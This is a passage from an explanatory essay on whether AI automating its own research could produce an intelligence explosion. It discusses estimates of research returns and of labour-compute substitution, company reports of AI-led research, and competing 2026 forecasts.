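| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 100-fold | 2,550-fold |

When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute almost entirely, and an explosion requires r to exceed 1. When σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

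So σ = 1 is another real threshold, but a value below it can still allow a large acceleration. With equal weights, the ceiling on research effort is twice the original level when σ is 0.5 and 512 times that level when σ is 0.9. A company that could increase its research effort a hundredfold might change the world before the ceiling limited it.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

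But experiments also need more compute as models grow, so Whitfill and Wu's second version replaces the amount of compute with the number of nearly full-size experiments a company can run. It gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

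The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute from only one company in one year, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of nearly full-size experiments constant, which is a serious weakness in the second estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over the years.

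The first estimate isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but it is on the other side of 1, the decisive value in their theory.

Which version is right may depend on how well small experiments predict full-scale results. If they predict them well, a company can run thousands of small experiments, and careful design can save a lot of compute. But small experiments can mislead. In the comparison described earlier, the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, so small experiments would have understated it. AI systems that do research might also become better than people at extrapolating from small experiments, which would make compute less of a bottleneck.

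### How large are the returns?

Estimating r requires a measure of research input and a measure of progress, and both are hard to find. For example, people usually rate chess programs in Elo points, but Erdil and colleagues convert the ratings of the program Stockfish into efficiency, treating about 99 points as equivalent to halving the computing time. A steady rise in rating therefore becomes exponential growth in efficiency. They choose a scale on which exponentially growing research should eventually produce exponential growth in A.

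It is often unclear whom to count as research input. For example, Stockfish's progress might depend only on its own developers or on everyone who works on game-playing programs. Counting people also leaves out the compute used in their experiments. If growth in compute caused part of the progress, attributing all of it to researchers overestimates r.

Even long records can provide little information. From 1948 to 2014, productivity in the United States grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which suggests an r of about 0.27. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full formula and got 0.25. But the two series rose together so closely that 67 years of data provided only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The fit couldn't rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13).

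Software seems to have higher returns than the economy as a whole. Forethought reports that Epoch's estimates for several areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5. It also cites Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which estimates r at 1.2 for each doubling of cognitive work alone, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. These ranges leave the question open, and Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software progress alone would accelerate after full automation.

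Davidson and Houlden also estimate how large an explosion would be. Their model includes the initial boost from automated researchers, the distance to physical limits and the diminishing returns from adding parallel researchers. They estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A limited explosion is therefore their most likely outcome, even though the simple formula reaches infinity when r is above a threshold.

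Other feedback loops could make up for a weak software loop. AI could design better chips, and robots could build more chip factories. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research on computing hardware has brought about five doublings of performance per dollar, although the figure for cognitive work alone would be lower. It puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip design together, and at 90% if AI also automates chip production. These figures ignore regulation and conflict. Acceleration that depends on chip production would also start much more slowly, because new factories take years to build.

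### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses 2026 data for a rough test of how much extra research input a software improvement produces. Algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of 1. Multiplying efficiency by 1.1 adds about 0.62 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain an acceleration, those 0.62 points must raise research input by more than 10%, or about 15% per index point.

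The actual productivity gain seems to have been about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so a 10% improvement in software produced only about 5.5% more research input.

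The fourfold gain is probably too high. In a review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and lack of detail, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The calculation also treats engineers' productivity as if it were all research input. Correcting either problem would put the loop further below the threshold.

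But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the rate over those nine would have been about 15% per point, right at the threshold. The result also depends on r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites one estimate that efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year. If research input still tripled each year, r would be 2.1 and the loop would need only 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But research input has probably grown faster too, which would bring r back down. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. So the evidence doesn't reliably show which side of the threshold AI companies are on.

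One experiment suggests a reason why returns might fall quickly. AI agents and people both worked on a public challenge to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but got almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept making progress, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. If frontier research works the same way, running many more copies of the same AI will help much less than the simple formula implies. A more capable AI might still find improvements that the current one can't.

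### How much research does AI lead?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of the data, in which Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

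The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve, and two data points aren't enough to choose between them. A straight line through the two figures has Claude leading 51% of the work in February 2027 and 100% a year later. If the odds instead keep multiplying at the same rate, which produces an S-curve, the share would be about 92% by February 2027.

AI can lead a task without replacing the people who used to do it. If AI took over 26% of the work and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI could speed up research more by also helping with work that people lead. Anthropic's contributors merge about eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that this implies coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports progress on reproducing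 published results, a more research-like skill. In 2024, models could reproduce about 20% of the results in a test called CORE-Bench, and fifteen months later they had nearly mastered it.

### Two forecasts from November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecast sharply within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

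The group had not expected this. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

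Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion about why it was wrong. One likely difficulty is that employees have to become much more than 1.7 times as productive to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. For example, if half of normal progress comes from software and half from growing compute, which AI doesn't yet speed up, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute also matter equally and σ is 1, researchers have to be nearly six times as productive. The August forecast relied partly on how much AI was helping engineers to code, and reported gains of that size were rare.

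Several of the group's new forecasts don't use the feedback loop. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a date of July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and extending the reported gains in labour productivity gives mid-2028. Another method keeps the old model but uses only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. Its median is February 2027, or somewhat later if those futures must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

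Conditioning on an event that was so unlikely under the model is risky, because the event is also evidence against the model. If someone initially saw a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 50% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up in that case, seeing the speed-up should raise the 10% to about 58%. The forecasts also don't independently confirm METR's findings, because Lifland and colleagues call those findings the biggest single reason they changed their minds. If reinforcement learning caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, as nostalgebraist suggests, the 1.7-fold figure and the weight on 2027 are both too high.

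Ege Erdil, first author of *Estimating Idea Production*, expects much slower progress. In a debate on 27 November that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The AI Futures group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will reach a similar level of ability a year earlier.

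The published estimates of r and σ include values on either side of their thresholds, so they are compatible with both forecasts. METR's *Notes* also include a February 2026 simplification of the AI Futures model that put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. The model's structure allows later dates, and the forecast depends heavily on how much one trusts the recent acceleration.

### What a twofold speed-up can't show

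A company can double its pace of progress even if r is below 1. Automation increases the amount of research, which raises the growth rate at once. After that, the growth rate rises or falls depending on r.

Suppose software efficiency was tripling each year, and AI then takes over all the research and doubles the growth rate. If β is 1 and the number of chips stays fixed, the formula gives these growth rates, as multiples of the original one:

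| Months after automation | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 16.5 |

If r is 0.8, progress returns to its old rate after about 27 months, when software is 32 times as efficient. If r is 1.2, the formula reaches infinity on the same date. After six months, however, the growth rate is 1.6 times the original in the first case and 2.6 times in the second, and METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's speed-up included both values.

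Progress at real companies is harder to interpret because automation is still increasing. Each newly automated task adds another boost, so progress could speed up for a year or two with r at 0.8, then slow down once little was left to automate. More chips would also raise the growth rate. Acceleration alone therefore doesn't show that the loop has passed its threshold.

The most direct test would be whether software progress speeds up while staff and compute stay the same. Leading companies are unlikely to hold either constant, so researchers would have to subtract the effect of growth in both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that companies publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, as well as the compute used to train models since 2024. Researchers could use those figures to estimate r separately from the growth in inputs. Randomised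 trials could measure how much each new model adds to research output, which would replace the rough estimate of 9% per index point.

A company could measure σ by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so the paper suggests asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise research effort 1.33-fold if σ were 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it were 2, a difference few managers could judge. With ten times the researchers, the increases would be 1.8-fold and 4.3-fold. Companies could test this larger increase directly by giving some teams ten times as many AI agents and the same compute for experiments.
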